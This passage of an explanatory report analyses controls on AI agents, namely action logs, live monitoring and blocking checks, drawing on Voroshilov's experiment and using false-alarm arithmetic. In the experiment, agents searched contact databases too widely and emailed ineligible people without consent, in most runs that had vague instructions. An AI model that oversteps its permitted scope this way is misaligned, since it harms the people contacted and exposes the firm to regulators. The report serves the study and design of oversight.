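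Voroshilov reports that the log had no effect on any outcome measure. The experiment did not test the log by itself, because every version with added controls included it. But the log only recorded what the agent did, and nobody in the simulation read it, so there is no obvious way it could have changed the result. The runs without added controls also come close to a test of logging alone, because Voroshilov's software recorded every tool call in them for research purposes. In those runs, 13 of the 15 agents still emailed ineligible people.

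The experiment could not show whether a log helps when somebody reads it. Each email was accurate and well written, so a person who read only the emails would have found nothing wrong. The violation was in who received them, so a reviewer would have had to check the recipients against the three conditions.

Voroshilov nevertheless expects a licensed firm to value the log more than any other control, because the firm must be able to show a regulator how it supervised its agent. Without a log, the firm could show only the emails that were sent, not the occasions when the agent came under pressure and refused. The log therefore helps the firm, but the people in the database were helped by the controls that stopped the emails, not by the log.

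Watching the log live could have given useful warning of violations. In the 15 runs where the instructions stated the conditions, the agent searched too widely every time but emailed ineligible people only four times. Stopping it at the first wide search would have prevented those four violations but interrupted 11 runs that would have ended without one. With vague instructions, the same policy would have prevented 13 violations and interrupted only two harmless runs.

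Zero violations in 15 runs is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 18%, although a check that refuses every ineligible address is much less likely to fail unexpectedly than an instruction is. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. A second model, GPT-4o, also searched too widely in both of its runs, but Voroshilov did not test the controls on it.

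### What blocking costs

A check that runs before an action avoids the two biggest losses in the earlier formula. It reviews every action it covers in time, and all the damage is still avoidable. If it covers 90% of harmful actions and recognises 60% of them, the same values as before, the firm avoids:

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

That is 54% of the harm, compared with 8% for the log. The comparison slightly favors the check, because the check has to decide immediately, while a reviewer can look at later events and ask questions.

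The check can also stop legitimate work. Voroshilov saw no false alarms in 25 runs with all four controls, but in those runs the search limit had already kept ineligible people out, so the check had no bad emails to refuse. Without the search limit or the statement of the task, the check refused two to 12 attempts per run. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four controls, and in two of them the agent emailed nobody. The check prevented the violations, but the agent wasted time because it did not know what it was allowed to do.

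The conditions in that experiment were also easy to check, since a contact either had recorded consent or did not. False alarms are more likely when the rule requires judgement. Suppose the document agent's firm installs software that guesses whether an email is harmful, and it wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. If one of the 400 emails sent each month is harmful, the software will stop about eight harmless emails a month and a harmful one about every two months. With about 16 false alarms for each harmful email caught, staff may soon start releasing everything the software stops. If it wrongly stopped only 0.1% of harmless emails, there would be fewer false alarms than harmful emails caught.

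Blocking therefore works best for clear rules, such as refusing any outside address that the task does not need, especially when the action is hard to undo. For vaguer suspicions, it may be better to send the email and flag it in the log, since a false alarm then takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time. The firm can also use the log to decide whether a new check should block emails, by running it for a month without blocking anything and counting how many of the emails it would have stopped were legitimate.
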